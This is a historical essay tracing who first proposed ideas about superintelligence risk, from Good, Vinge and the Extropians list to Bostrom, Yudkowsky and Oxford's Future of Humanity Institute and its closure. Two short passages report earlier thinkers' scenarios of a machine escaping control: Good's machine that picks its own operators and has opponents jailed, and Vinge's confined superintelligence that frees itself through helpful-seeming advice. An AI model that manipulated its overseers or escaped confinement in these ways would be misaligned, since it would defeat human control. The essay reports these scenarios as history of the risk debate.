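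*The Superintelligent Will* seems to have been the first paper in which Bostrom argued at length to academic philosophers that a superintelligence's goals could make it dangerous. It came out in May 2012, more than thirteen years after the post to Yudkowsky, and he thanked three anonymous referees for their comments. The concept of existential risk had first appeared in a transhumanist journal, and the paperclip example in a volume that few philosophers were likely to read. *Astronomical Waste* appeared in an ordinary philosophy journal, but it is about delay and extinction in general, not an AI's goals.

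Bostrom's transhumanist work also appeared in philosophy outlets. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) presented the movement's aims in a philosophical collection on ethics, and a philosophy journal reprinted it two years later. He also wrote a chapter for a Cambridge handbook of AI with Yudkowsky, his old opponent from the list. The chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed how to make AIs safe as they approach human intelligence, and how to ensure that more intelligent ones use their abilities for good.

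## How much did Bostrom take from other people?

By the time Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that handbook chapter, they had been arguing with and borrowing from each other for more than a decade. Bostrom also borrowed from scientists, philosophers and other people on the lists. Some of these borrowings are hard to prove, because he may never have read the earlier writer who had the same idea. The best evidence is a post, reference or acknowledgement in which he named someone himself.

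### Older scientists and philosophers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that I. J. Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Writing for computer scientists in 1965, he argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every such activity could design better machines than they could. It would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was then working at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory south of the city, decades before Bostrom came to Oxford.

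Muehlhauser quotes other passages in which Good went further. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

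This is very close to the manipulative superintelligence that Bostrom described in 1996. Good's work came first, but Bostrom had probably not read it by then, and Good's ideas may well have reached him second-hand. When Bostrom explained runaway self-improvement to Hanson that September, he credited it to Dan Clemmensen, who had posted about it the day before. Good is also missing from the 104 references in Bostrom's *Existential Risks*. Bostrom did use Good's phrase about the last invention in August 1998, but he could have found it in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes it.

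Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, is a much more certain source. In the essay he distinguished weak from strong superhumanity and asked whether a dog's mind running at great speed would ever reach human insight. Bostrom used both the distinction and the dog example in his FAQ entry. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he referred to "what has been called" weak superintelligence, so he did not claim the term as his own.

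Vinge also argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set him free. The machine Bostrom imagined in 1996 was also a million times faster than a human brain and also worked through advice. But he didn't mention Vinge, and many people would pick the number a million, so the similarity may be a coincidence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called Vinge's essay "seminal" and then stopped using the word "singularity", which he thought had acquired "techno-utopian connotations".

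Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He also took Moravec's answer to the objection that AI researchers had promised too much before. In a passage Bostrom quoted at length, Moravec explained that AI programs had run for decades on machines with roughly the power of an insect's brain. Computers became cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the 1960s to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. On this account, AI had failed for lack of powerful hardware, which would soon be available.

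Moravec may also have influenced Bostrom's view that people should build superintelligence soon. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that a culture without them would eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster. Bostrom made a similar case in *Existential Risks*, though he was mainly worried about nanotechnology rather than asteroids. He cited *Mind Children* in the paper, but not for this argument.

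John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, had made human extinction a subject for philosophers in *The End of the World* (1996). Bostrom called the book "excellent", referred readers to its first two chapters for more detail on some of his own scenarios, and thanked Leslie for comments. Leslie had also defended the doomsday argument, which Bostrom wrote about in *Mind*. Their estimates of the risk were similar too. Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, a figure Bostrom (2009) cited. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, although his category was wider than extinction.

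Good wrote before there was an organised transhumanist movement, and Leslie seems to have had no connection with it, but Moravec and Vinge were both connected with it. The Extropians recommended Moravec's *Mind Children* to newcomers. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) forecast cheap human-level hardware by the 2020s and appeared in the first volume of the WTA's journal, which Bostrom was editing. Vinge debated with the Extropians in person, or at least by email.

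### Working on an idea together

That debate took place between 6 and 19 September 1998. Hanson organised it and later collected some of the posts. He thought discussions of the Singularity usually broke up into lists of possibilities, with no single view getting enough criticism for anyone to make progress. So he asked everyone to concentrate on Vinge's view.

Vinge had told Bostrom that computers would run simulations faster than brains can, and that the resulting progress could look almost vertical to humans. Hanson objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains stayed equally fast, and had hardly sped up in the last century while computers became much faster. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking power to matter, but that they would overtake all human brains combined within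 a few decades if they kept improving. Hanson calculated that even then the world's total thinking power might only double every two years, and he doubted that this was fast enough to produce the progress Vinge described.

Bostrom had proposed a different route, through nanotechnology and uploading. Hanson left it aside because he believed Vinge had rejected it. Vinge then wrote that he hadn't rejected it, and that uploading had the advantage of avoiding most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. He added that a sped-up copy of a human mind would be superhuman only in the weak sense. Hanson then gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and decided that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come once there were superhumans.

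Finney also questioned the popular idea that humans could understand posthumans no better than insects understand humans. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it is right to avoid humans as it would any large animal. People might similarly use general principles to predict a few things about far superior minds. Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis is a prediction of this kind, though there is no sign that he got it from Finney.

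The participants did not agree, but they separated questions that people often treated as one, such as whether superhuman minds would arrive and how quickly things would change afterwards. Bostrom's academic paper *Existential Risks* cites Hanson's collection, alongside books by Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, as literature on superintelligence.

### Other debts to people on the lists

Hanson was probably Bostrom's most useful critic. In 1996 he made Bostrom explain why a single AI might get far ahead of the others. Eight references in *Existential Risks* are to works Hanson wrote, co-wrote or edited, more than for anyone except Bostrom himself. They include the paper on space colonists that Bostrom had mentioned on the mailing list, and others on uploading and on the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that might explain why nobody has seen aliens.

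Hanson's concern with competition is also recognisable in the appendix to that paper, where Bostrom described how evolution could destroy what people value:

1. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution could become very fast.
2. Minds that spent some of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" would compete less well than minds that didn't.
3. Unless somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists could die out.
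4. A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose out to societies that did not.
5. Only a singleton could impose such a tax everywhere.

Bostrom took much of the problem from Hanson, but he proposed the singleton as a solution himself. Hanson was inclined to trust competition among many powers, so he would not have reached that conclusion.

Clemmensen deserves more credit than he usually gets. Besides warning in 1996 that humanity could die as a side effect, he hoped that a superintelligence would develop a morality that included preserving humanity, and he was trying to work out how transhumanists could help. Bostrom came to both points later but did not thank Clemmensen in *Existential Risks* or *Superintelligence*. He may have forgotten where he first met the ideas, or thought they were common property by then.

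Eric Drexler influenced Bostrom largely through his books. Bostrom relied on him in the 1996 argument with Hanson. *Existential Risks* puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in its list of sudden disasters, and cites Drexler on the "active shield", a worldwide defence against destructive microscopic robots. So for several years, Bostrom worried most about a danger he had learned about from Drexler.

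Anders Sandberg is harder to connect with a single idea. Bostrom thanked Sandberg, Finney, Hanson, Peter McCluskey and Carl Feynman for their comments on *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. At least four of the five posted to the Extropians list, so Bostrom was relying on its members for feedback much as other academics rely on their colleagues. In *Superintelligence*, he thanked Sandberg for discussions, for detailed comments and for advice or research help. The only other person he thanked for all three was Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI.

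### Does *Superintelligence* restate Yudkowsky?

Ben Goertzel (2015) argued that Yudkowsky's posts and essays had already expressed every big idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, usually more informally. He headed one part of his review essay, also called *Superintelligence*, "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". In his view, Bostrom had then presented the ideas with the care of a very good analytic philosopher. Goertzel made a similar point about the philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2010 article on the Singularity gave more exact versions of arguments familiar from Vinge and Kurzweil.

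Goertzel knew Bostrom and Yudkowsky and had read them for years. He was building AI himself and thought they both exaggerated the danger, but this gave him no obvious reason to favor either. He admitted that his description "isn't quite fair to Bostrom", who had contributed many detailed ideas. He was also more cautious in his abstract, where he wrote that nearly all the core ideas appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently".

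Brundage (2015) reviewed the same book and judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work on long-term AI risk. This is compatible with Goertzel's charge, because a book can improve on earlier work while containing few new ideas. Brundage was also comparing it with conference papers, edited volumes and journalism, whereas Goertzel had Yudkowsky's posts in mind.

Dates are a better test. Goertzel's early evidence is *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of research. If AIs did the research, each doubling would halve the time to the next one. The gaps would shrink from two years to one, then to six months and three months, so in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky estimated that this would happen in 2021 and added that he would like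 to do it sooner. Goertzel remembered him as more excited than frightened in those years. The essay is good evidence that Yudkowsky recognized early how fast an intelligence explosion could be, but Bostrom was already arguing in September 1996 that a superintelligence could annihilate humanity.

The table compares dates for several central ideas. Most of the last column comes from Muehlhauser's timeline, which also quotes a 1966 prediction by Maxwell Cade that superhuman machines would lead to "a single supreme central authority" over the Earth.

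| Idea | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Someone earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve themselves at a runaway pace | September 1996 | 1996 | Good, 1959 |
| An AI could kill everyone without malice | March 1999 | 2001 or earlier | Clemmensen, September 1996 |
| A superintelligence need not be good | December 1998 | After December 1998 | Good, 1959, by implication |
| Its builders should choose its values | December 1998 | 2001 or earlier | Good, 1959 |
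| A single power could control everything | 1998 | 2001 or earlier | Cade, 1966 |
| It could work out what people would want on reflection | 2003 | 2004 | Good, 1982, in part |

This comparison contradicts Goertzel's claim that Yudkowsky came first every time. In December 1998, Bostrom argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, while Yudkowsky wanted to leave morality to the machines. On another of the book's themes, neither was ahead. In the same exchange, Bostrom wrote that the 150,000 people who die every day had to be seen against everyone who might yet live, and Yudkowsky wrote that the probability of success mattered more than a delay of centuries. This was the main idea of *Astronomical Waste*, which appeared five years later, although Bostrom's case for waiting a year had appealed to the survival of people already alive.

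### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the last step in 2003. Bostrom's arguments came first, but Yudkowsky does not credit them with that step. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2002 he was still imagining AIs as improved versions of human minds. He attributes the change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write about something like an "Outcome Pump", a physical process that steers events towards a result without thinking. If something can be that effective without a mind, it is easier to believe that a very effective AI could lack human feelings.

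Yudkowsky seems embarrassed by this account, which is some reason to believe it. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and an argument someone rejects at nineteen may seem more persuasive a few years later. The account also explains how he stopped picturing humanlike minds, which happened after he had decided to design an AI's values.

*Creating Friendly AI* came out in the middle of this change. Yudkowsky circulated several drafts before he released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, with praise from Drexler and Goertzel. He used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans and don't harm them, even after they have improved far beyond the human level. He thought it unwise to rely on force or ignorance to restrain such a system. He wanted it to take account of what its programmers had intended, so that it could do the right thing even if they had defined the right thing badly.

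Bostrom had proposed something like this to Yudkowsky in December 1998, when he suggested that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by "good". Yudkowsky developed the idea into a near-book-length design, and Bostrom had nothing comparable at the time. The design had chapters on how programmers might teach an AI, how the AI might catch its own mistakes and how its goals might go wrong.

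Bostrom then learned from Yudkowsky. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gives the example of an AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device. *Creating Friendly AI* has a very similar example, in which the machine is trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky introduced it as something a sceptic might bring up, so he may not have invented it either. Bostrom referred readers to draft 0.9 of Yudkowsky's work for further analysis, and cited it again for the idea that a friendly superintelligence could serve as a singleton. He also thanked Brian Atkins, who had helped Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute, for comments.

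Bostrom and Yudkowsky continued to exchange ideas about extrapolated values. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested asking an AI to estimate people's considered judgements. A year later, Yudkowsky published "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Bostrom discussed this proposal over several pages of *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky may not have got the idea from Bostrom's paper, since he had already been working on programmers' intentions in 2001.

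In their later work, Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew on each other. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In the chapter on AI, he used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. When Bostrom (2009) wrote that the actions of superintelligent machines could determine whether humanity has a future, he cited Yudkowsky rather than his own earlier papers.

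The acknowledgements in *Superintelligence* are limited evidence of what Bostrom took from other people. He thanked sixty people for discussions, including the philosophers Derek Parfit, Peter Singer and Daniel Dennett, as well as Hanson, Drexler, Sandberg, Pearce, James Hughes and Yudkowsky, who comes last because the list is alphabetical. Yudkowsky is not among the eleven people whom Bostrom thanked for especially detailed comments. He evidently mattered to the book, but the acknowledgements don't connect him, or most of the others, with any particular idea.

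### Who deserves credit for what?

Bostrom took the intelligence explosion from Good, the lower hardware estimate from Moravec, coherent extrapolated volition from Yudkowsky, and the early warnings about nanotechnology from Drexler. He opened *Superintelligence* with Hanson's estimates of historical growth rates, though he placed little weight on them. By these estimates, the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones, so another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

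Bostrom has the best claim to the concept of existential risk as he defined it, and to his classification of these risks as bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, although he borrowed the names. "Bang" and "whimper" come from T. S. Eliot, and the philosopher John Earman had already used all four terms in the title of a book on general relativity. The concept of a singleton is also Bostrom's. Cade had expected a dictatorship, which is only one form a singleton could take. Bostrom also named the orthogonality thesis and defended it in 2012, although the distinction between intelligence and motives is much older.

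*Existential Risks* contains two more proposals that appear to be Bostrom's own. The first is "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Drexler's wish to have shields ready before destructive robots is a special case. The second is "Maxipok", a moral rule of thumb that says to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. Bostrom contrasted it with maximin, which says to choose the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction entirely, he joked, under maximin everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

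The idea of giving a superintelligence good values, and of letting it help to interpret them, came from an exchange of ideas. Clemmensen and Good had both asked for good values, Bostrom defended that approach against Yudkowsky, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky then took turns developing the proposal. Bostrom's argument for a singleton also owes much to Hanson's objections. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the "membrane" around his writing as fairly permeable, letting his own ideas out and other people's in while he worked, and he admitted that the influences were "too many to fully document".

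## What did the Oxford post change?

Bostrom joined Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2003 on a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship, a temporary post for one researcher. In 2004 he and Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, gave a series of graduate lectures. Bostrom lists the series in his CV as "Human Enhancement, Artificial Beings, and the Future of Humanity".

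Savulescu also told Bostrom about a possible donor, James Martin, a futurist who had made his money in information technology and written more than 100 books. Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraisers. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) retells an FHI legend in which Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors and won him over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which, and Martin died in 2013, so the story may have been embellished over time. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI for three years.

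Bostrom had made similar arguments on mailing lists for years, but they had not led to an institute. The fellowship brought him to Oxford, the university Martin funded.

FHI's original purpose was much wider than AI, so Oxford did not take Bostrom on to warn people about it. Sandberg's history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), quotes its first website, which said FHI was to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" and would study how new technology might change human beings. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of enhancement. FHI's members had discussed dangerous AI for years, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risks and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI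 held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and then hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

### Money, staff and access

Most of the figures below are Sandberg's. The Leverhulme grant and the dates of the European one come from Bostrom's CV.

| Source | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grants | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
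| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2 million | 2015–2020 |
| Leverhulme Trust | £2 million | 2016–2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |

The first four rows add up to about £4.2 million. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave more than three times as much in its 2018 grant alone. Much of that grant remained unspent because the philosophy faculty could process few new appointments and later stopped them.

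In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to Sandberg, or about 50, according to Bostrom.

While money was short, FHI's researchers had to write papers that other academics would accept as scholarly work. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg admits that they did some of this work to satisfy grants. Amlin's funding, for example, required research on insurance. Later donors asked for less, and researchers felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic outlets. They never had to teach, but in exchange they accepted contracts of two or three years, and Bostrom offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them.

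Oxford also gave Bostrom a place to invite people. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at its 2011 conference, where Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. In 2013 Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, gave the main address at another conference FHI hosted. Oxford University Press published three of Bostrom's books. He briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, and he and at least seven of his colleagues spoke to the British parliament.

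### People from the lists

Bostrom hired Anders Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians list, as one of the first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Philosophers interviewed Sandberg in July 2005, and he started in January 2006. He and Bostrom both lodged with the philosopher Derek Parfit. Eric Drexler joined FHI in 2011. Robin Hanson, an old opponent of Bostrom's from the list, kept his job as an economist at George Mason University in Virginia and became an FHI research associate, so both men now had the institute's name on their work.

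Yudkowsky never joined FHI's staff, but he wrote for its blog and for Bostrom's books. On 4 June 2006 he finished drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sent them to SL4, the Extropians' list, the WTA's list and several others, asking readers to report any gross mistakes (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). Subscribers to transhumanist lists could check parts of an Oxford University Press book two years before it came out.

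The blog, *Overcoming Bias*, opened in November 2006 and covered how people can correct for errors such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Hanson wrote the first post, Hal Finney and Bostrom followed the next day, and Peter McCluskey was also among the founding group. All four had posted to the Extropians list. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog that week, introduced them and Yudkowsky as transhumanist thinkers and described the blog as part of FHI. The contributors kept the transhumanist label when they gained the FHI one.

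Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts on Overcoming Bias, according to its *About* page. From June to December 2008 they debated on the blog whether the first group to build a self-improving AI would quickly leave everyone else behind. Hanson and Bostrom had argued about the same question in 1996. Yudkowsky moved to a new site, *Less Wrong*, early in 2009.

Yudkowsky probably gained some credibility from Oxford's reputation in the meantime. In October 2008 the blogger nameandnature (2008) recommended *Overcoming Bias* to friends as the blog of "Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute" and introduced Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors. This is only one reader, but anyone who followed the recommendation would have met Yudkowsky's ideas under the name of a university where he had no post.

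Oxford has also received credit for ideas that people brought with them. Sandberg includes existential risk and the singleton among the concepts "originally invented at FHI" (the Future of Humanity Institute), though both are older than the institute. He had been on the list himself, so he probably wrote too quickly. FHI's closing web page correctly labels Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks "pre-FHI".

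### Did people listen because it was Oxford?

Bostrom thought the university protected him. In a 2018 poem he compared FHI's researchers to superheroes whose costumes blend in with academic gowns and whose unusual habits are "shielded from ridicule". Newspapers also liked to mention Oxford. Sandberg collected some of the sillier headlines, including one about an "Oxford boffin" who feared human extinction and one about an "Oxford prof" and rogue robots. Newspapers couldn't describe Yudkowsky this way, because he had left high school to teach himself and worked for the non-profit he had helped to found, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

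The Oxford name mattered less to people who knew the subject or the university well. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted whether there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences. The researchers had to persuade them with technical work. A don from another department told Ough that Oxford's own philosophers were not much impressed either.

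Yudkowsky did not always need a university either. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that he debated Yudkowsky again at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson had a professorship and a link to Oxford, but the vote was about even. He warned against reading much into the swing, since the more contrarian speaker usually gains votes in such debates.

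Two of Bostrom's books make a more useful comparison. Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008 and *Superintelligence* in 2014. He was running FHI when each came out, and the first included Yudkowsky's chapter on the danger of AI. The first book helped establish an academic field, but FHI stayed small and short of money. *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and much larger grants followed. Oxford's name was on both books, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The comparison is imperfect, because a collection by 26 experts was never likely to become a bestseller.

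The ideas were not new in 2014 either, whether or not Goertzel was right that Yudkowsky had expressed them all first, so something else must have changed.

Machine learning was advancing quickly by the early 2010s, and a warning about very capable machines sounded less like science fiction than it had in 2008. This helps explain why the public was ready for a book on the subject, but not why they chose Bostrom's, since Yudkowsky was giving similar warnings at the same time.

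Famous readers also helped. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book publicly, and Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Musk also gave money, which Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. FHI received some of it through the Future of Life Institute's grants. These endorsements can explain sales and donations, but not what convinced the endorsers.

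They may simply have thought it was a good book. On his website, Bostrom quotes ten reactions to *Superintelligence*, and none mentions Oxford. He chose the quotations, and people seldom praise a book for its author's employer, so this is weak evidence. But it fits with Brundage's favourable review.

But the two explanations overlap, because the Oxford post seems to have helped Bostrom write a good book. He worked on the subject for about five years with no obligation to teach, and a study group at FHI discussed his drafts. Russell had spoken at an FHI conference the year before the book came out, and he later wrote that the book "marks the beginning of a new era". Yudkowsky also had a full-time research job, so paid time alone was not enough to produce such a book. Still, Oxford probably mattered more for the working conditions and contacts it gave Bostrom than for its prestige.

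Grants from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, are poor evidence that Bostrom had persuaded outsiders, because the foundation was already close to FHI. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Toby Ord, one of FHI's early researchers, helped found the movement, and its members had taken up FHI's ideas about existential risk.

### Why did Oxford close FHI?

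In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Late in 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The university has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure after doing so. The spokesperson acknowledged FHI's "important contribution" to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. The university told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that the decision was "difficult". Bostrom gave Ough a more specific account, which Oxford has not contradicted. He said the university had told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that when he asked whether his 1996 email with the racial slur was involved,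 it said no.

The dates partly support that answer. The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email with his apology in January 2023, so the email did not start FHI's troubles. It could still have influenced the final decision, even though the university had investigated and cleared him by then.

FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it worldwide and had been offered a grant. Accepting the money would have been too complicated for the university, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. FHI's largest team, which worked on the governance of AI,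 left the university in 2021 to escape such restrictions.

The faculty also had complaints about FHI. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email service and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the bill. These were small offences, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more independence, which was poorly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes much of this and writes that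 FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

The faculty and FHI also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then FHI was larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Some insiders also doubted FHI's standards, including Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, who thought a good part of the research was of low quality. The faculty kept the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional way, so its objection to FHI can't have been to the subject alone.

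This complicates the idea that Oxford made AI risk respectable. The university's name helped Bostrom with journalists and officials, but he never fully won over Oxford's philosophers and spent little time trying. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

### Bostrom since 2024

In 2024 Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit where he is the principal researcher. By "macrostrategy" he means the study of how present choices connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. He told Ough he had had his "fill of academia".

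His book *Deep Utopia* came out three weeks before FHI closed, from Ideapress rather than a university press. In it he asks how people could find meaning if superintelligence went well and machines could do everything for them. Some readers thought the book showed he had become more optimistic, but he told Ough that his thinking had not fundamentally shifted. He had written about the dangers first because they seemed more urgent. Newspapers still gave him attention, but he was already famous, so we can't tell much from this about how he would have fared without Oxford in 2014.

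He has also continued to write about the interests of AIs. He and Carl Shulman wrote *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, on how humans might live alongside AIs that have moral status and perhaps political rights. His 2025 CV lists it as forthcoming in a Cambridge journal. His 2024 working paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powerful beings elsewhere in the universe may have preferences or agreements that bear on how people should develop AI, an idea few Extropians would have found too strange.

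In 2026 Bostrom wrote on his website that superintelligence was "presumably not very far off" and that he was mostly thinking about AI. He added that people could have used the years since *Superintelligence* to prepare, but had "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips".

He now keeps some distance from the movement he helped to organise. The same website counts the belief that he is a "gung-ho transhumanist" among the misconceptions about his work, and he has written "Feels like from another era" beside the Transhumanist FAQ. But he still links to the FAQ, and he lists transhumanism among the ideas he originated or helped to develop.

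## Is "originated or legitimized" a false choice?

Bostrom can list the ideas he originated or helped to develop without saying which he did for each, but other writers tend to choose for him. Hecker, in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, treats him as the originator, crediting the "Oxford Philosopher" with introducing existential risk research in the early 2000s. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that Bostrom and others made an old transhumanist agenda acceptable to academics and policymakers by rebranding it as a concern for safety and human welfare.

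A false dichotomy presents two options as exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one must be true, when in fact both or neither could be. A whole number must be either odd or even, but asking whether Charles Dickens was a novelist or a journalist is a mistake, because he was both, and many writers are neither.

If Bostrom could have both originated the fear of AI and legitimized it, then showing that he made it respectable doesn't show that somebody else thought of it. And if he could also have contributed in some other way, he may have added more than respectability even if somebody else thought of it first.

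The computer scientist Jan Leike credited Bostrom with something close to both. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), he wrote that Bostrom "picked up on this issue very early" and gave it credibility with *Superintelligence*. Leike dated the early contribution to a 2003 paper, seven years after Bostrom's argument with Hanson on the Extropians list. "Picked up on" also suggests that Bostrom noticed an issue that already existed.

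### The argument from two memberships

Bostrom's career seems to offer a quick proof that the choice is false:

1. From 1996 until at least 2011, he belonged to both transhumanist networks and academic philosophy.
2. He stated some of his ideas about dangerous AI early on, among transhumanists.
3. He later won those ideas a hearing among academics, where he had a post and a reputation.
4. So one person both originated and legitimized ideas about AI risk.
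5. So anyone who asks which of the two philosophers did is offering a false choice.

The second step is true of only some ideas. Bostrom gave the Extropians the idea of the singleton, but he credited runaway self-improvement to Clemmensen. The third step is partly true, since many Oxford philosophers were not very impressed.

The first step matters less than it seems to. If Bostrom had left the mailing lists the day he became a philosopher, he could still have had an idea in one place and won acceptance for it in the other. The overlap matters because it rules out the reply that Bostrom the transhumanist had the ideas and Bostrom the philosopher later polished them. By the time he made the related point to Yudkowsky on the list, he had already doubted in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that superintelligences would share human motives. Nobody can tell whether he had that thought as a transhumanist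 or as a philosopher, and he probably didn't consider the question himself.

### Two acts with two dates

A critic can object that Bostrom first stated these ideas before Oxford could give him any authority. He had named the singleton by 1998 and published his definition of existential risk in 2002, but he did not arrive at Oxford until 2003.

A defender can reply that the argument mentions academic philosophy, not Oxford, and that Bostrom was already studying philosophy when he wrote his earliest surviving posts. But a doctoral student has little standing in the profession, so he could not have given his ideas much authority. The objection therefore defeats the claim that Bostrom originated and legitimized these ideas at the same time, but not the weaker claim that he did both at some point, which is all the fourth step requires.

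A harder objection to answer is that originating an idea and legitimizing it are separate acts even when one person does both. Someone who writes a song in 1998 and gets it onto the radio in 2012 has done two things, and we can still ask who wrote the song. Historians can likewise date an idea's first statement and its later success separately. If Bostrom is responsible for both, they should credit him for each, and they can do so without giving up the distinction.

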